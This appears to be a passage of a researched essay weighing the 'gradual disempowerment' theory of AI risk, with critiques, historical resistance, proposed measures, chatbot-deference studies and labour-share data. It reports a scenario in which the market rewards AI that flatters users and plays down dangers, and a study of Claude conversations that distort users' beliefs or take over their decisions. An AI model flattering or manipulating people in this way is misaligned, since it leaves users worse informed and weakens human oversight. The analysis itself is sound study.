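*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, argues that the economic case is unconvincing. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned the AI, the land and the companies. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. The heads of governments and AI companies would also keep their legal powers. The critic therefore expects power to become dangerously concentrated among a few people, and guesses that this or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to well-behaved AI.

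This objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about public oversight, because the critic accepts that most people could lose their influence. Legal ownership may not protect the remaining few forever either. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their initial wealth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose it to machines.

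Voters also keep their legal power in most versions of the scenario, and could use it to demand human staff or shut systems down. In practice, their ability to do this depends on whether the state could still function afterwards. If parliament ordered the agency in the example to stop using AI in its tenth year, the agency would have to close.

The critic's other main point is that AI could help people keep control. If AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended, leaders could ask them whether current policies would lead to a loss of control. Citizens could have AI representatives that read every bill and argued for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing such representatives, so the disagreement is about how much they would achieve.

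An honest warning is useful only if people want to hear it and can act on it. Two governments could both know that automating their armies was dangerous and still do it because each feared the other. The critic thinks a handful of powerful states and companies could agree to stop, especially if AI helped them negotiate. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons are a reason to doubt this, although leaders might try harder if their own power were at risk.

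The critic also tries to make the best case for the theory. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Honest AI loses market share. People gradually adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and come to see the warnings as an attack on their status. The critic found this case more convincing than expected.

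Handing over decisions might also be good. The critic points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A taxi passenger decides where to go without touching the wheel. This is a fair objection to treating delegation itself as the harm, but the passenger is in control only as long as the driver will stop or change destination when asked.

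Finally, the critic argues that society can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand and respond. More time would help if people's ability to respond stayed the same, but it can decline while they wait. In the agency example, waiting from the fifth year to the ninth gives managers four more years of experience with AI but lengthens recovery from two years to seven.

### Would people rebel in time?

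In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that sociologists would expect more resistance than Kulveit and colleagues do. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that slides towards catastrophe while people look on. The feedback loops in their accounts all make matters worse, although people who lose their jobs or autonomy often organise to get them back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI.

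Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. These differences make a worldwide, permanent loss of influence less likely, because a country that regretted its dependence could learn from one that had avoided it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would work against such differences, because if cautious countries grew more slowly, the strongest economies could be those whose citizens had the least influence.

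Resistance is a strong reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges, and AI may help governments detect and suppress unrest. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI arrives.

Protest also requires a visible target. Redundancies and data centres are easy to see, and residents have already blocked some data centres. When a tax office can no longer check its own software, people see nothing to protest against until something fails. Backlash is therefore more likely to slow job losses than the loss of institutional knowledge, though slowing the first may also slow the second, since workers who keep their jobs also keep their skills.

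### How anyone could tell

It is hard to disprove a theory in which people lose control while the economy grows and elections continue. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the subtle decline until they had given up authority. Even for military AI alone, it calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Published definitions also differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as ending in a critical event, while Kulveit and colleagues do not require one.

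Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular media that people create and the complexity of laws, among other things. These measures are useful, but complex laws aren't necessarily a result of AI, since tax laws were hard to understand long before AI could write them. A majority of voters already can't reliably get a government to do what they want, so researchers would need to measure how much influence people have now before they could say that AI had reduced it.

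Agencies could test their own dependence more directly by switching off an AI system for a week each year, with safeguards for urgent cases, and recording how much of the work their staff could do. If heavily automated agencies did as well on this test in five years as they do now, that would be good evidence against the theory's account of institutions. If they did steadily worse while their managers reported no problem, that would support the argument that the harm builds up unnoticed.

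### How readily people defer to chatbots

The evidence so far on how people use AI is mostly about individuals. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the first experiment, with 359 people, some worked alone while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one. People working alone got 46% right. Those with a chatbot got 71% right when it was programmed to be right and 32% when it was programmed to be wrong.

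When participants asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, although roughly half its answers were wrong. The researchers call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong answer was the intuitive one and some people would have given it anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research from Shaw and Nave's own business school, accepts that deferring can be rational when AI is more accurate. But it warns that people may lose their own judgement through disuse, and notice only when they need it.

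In another of the experiments, paying people a small amount for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%. So people can become more careful, but an office may struggle to create these conditions. A clerk who wrongly refuses a benefit may never learn of the mistake if the applicant doesn't appeal.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it is unclear whether the effect would be as large with a reliable system. Overseers need to be able to admit when they don't know, because that is often the reason to stop and check.

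Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with the AI safety researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over decisions that should reflect the user's values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

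Milder problems were more common when people discussed their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked the AI to write complete messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them word for word, which a few later regretted.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them more favourably than average. This supports the critic's scenario in which the market rewards AI that leaves people worse informed. However, users who submit ratings may differ from those who don't, and the mix of people submitting them may have changed over the year.

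The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since transcripts seldom show what people did next. It also provides little evidence about institutions. A person who lets a chatbot write love letters gives up some control over a relationship, but that doesn't make a government ministry harder to oversee. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through work, though their data can't test it. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more of the economy's decisions could stop reflecting human values.

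### The falling share of income that goes to workers

Economic statistics could offer broader evidence because they cover the whole society. The labour share, which is the part of income or output that workers receive as pay and benefits, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that, by a different measure, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share.

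Kulveit and colleagues' theory predicts that labour's share of national income will fall. The US share has fallen, but most of the decline came before chatbots spread, which is too early for AI to explain it. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

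Economists disagree about why workers' share of economic output has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation in general and changes in how businesses record their income. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI. AI could still push workers' share down much further.

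Even if AI were the cause, the figure would support only one step of the theory. Workers can receive a smaller share of a growing economy and still earn more. Many also own company shares through their pensions, and governments can redistribute profits through taxes. Above all, the labour share measures income, not influence. To support the rest of the theory, researchers would have to show that governments pay less attention to citizens as their labour matters less, and that AI is causing this.

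The evidence on institutions losing their skills is more relevant but much more limited. Lost knowledge among AUTO-WELF's caseworkers and the Polish doctors' lower detection rates both fit the theory, but neither shows that an institution has become unable to take back the work it delegated. There is reasonable evidence for several early steps of the process, but none so far that it leads to a permanent loss of human influence.

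### Does public tolerance drive the process?

If the process does happen, people's tolerance of AI may matter less than the polls suggest, because AI can be adopted without the approval of the people it affects. Armed forces are developing autonomous weapons under pressure from rivals, despite broad public opposition. Nevada, facing a backlog, sends benefit appeals through its AI tool without asking for consent. Many employers require their staff to use AI.

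On the other hand, opposition has stopped projects when somebody had the power to say no at a particular moment. Town councils refused permits for data centres, and California's legislature allowed only clinicians to deny patients medical treatment. Dependence that grows slowly offers few such moments, so it needs only the weakest kind of acceptance, which is that people don't object. The 41% of young voters who would hand most policy to AI matter less here than the much larger number who see nothing wrong with one more useful tool.

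Public opinion and competition also affect each other. Americans became more favourable to autonomous weapons when Gallup mentioned that other countries might develop them first, so competition can create tolerance that later looks like the cause of a policy. People may also come to approve of systems simply because they have lived with them for years. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities using a single poll taken after an agency has automated its work.

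Researchers could distinguish them by comparing places and following them over time:

| What to compare | If public tolerance drives automation | If competition and budgets drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies under similar pressure, in places with different opinions | Agencies automate more slowly where more people object | Agencies automate at about the same speed |
| Timing | Opinion softens before agencies automate | Agencies automate first and opinion follows |
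| The years after a scandal | Automation falls and stays low | Automation soon returns, perhaps under another name |
| Institutions with and without rivals | Unpopular uses are rare in both | Armies and trading firms automate early, even when people object |

Both causes could operate at once, in which case the results would fall between the two columns. Timing would be especially informative, but measuring it requires repeated surveys and good records of what each agency has automated, and few governments keep such records.

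An experiment could also test Kahn's point. A government could randomly choose half of its municipalities and require them to publish a yearly list of the tasks they could no longer do without AI. Researchers would then ask residents in both groups whether they accepted their municipality's total reliance on AI. If residents with a list objected and their councils hired people back, tolerance would have depended on not seeing the sum of many small decisions. If they objected and the councils carried on regardless, budgets and competition would have outweighed their objections. If residents read the list and still didn't mind, their tolerance would be real, and supporters of human oversight would have to persuade them that it was worth paying for.
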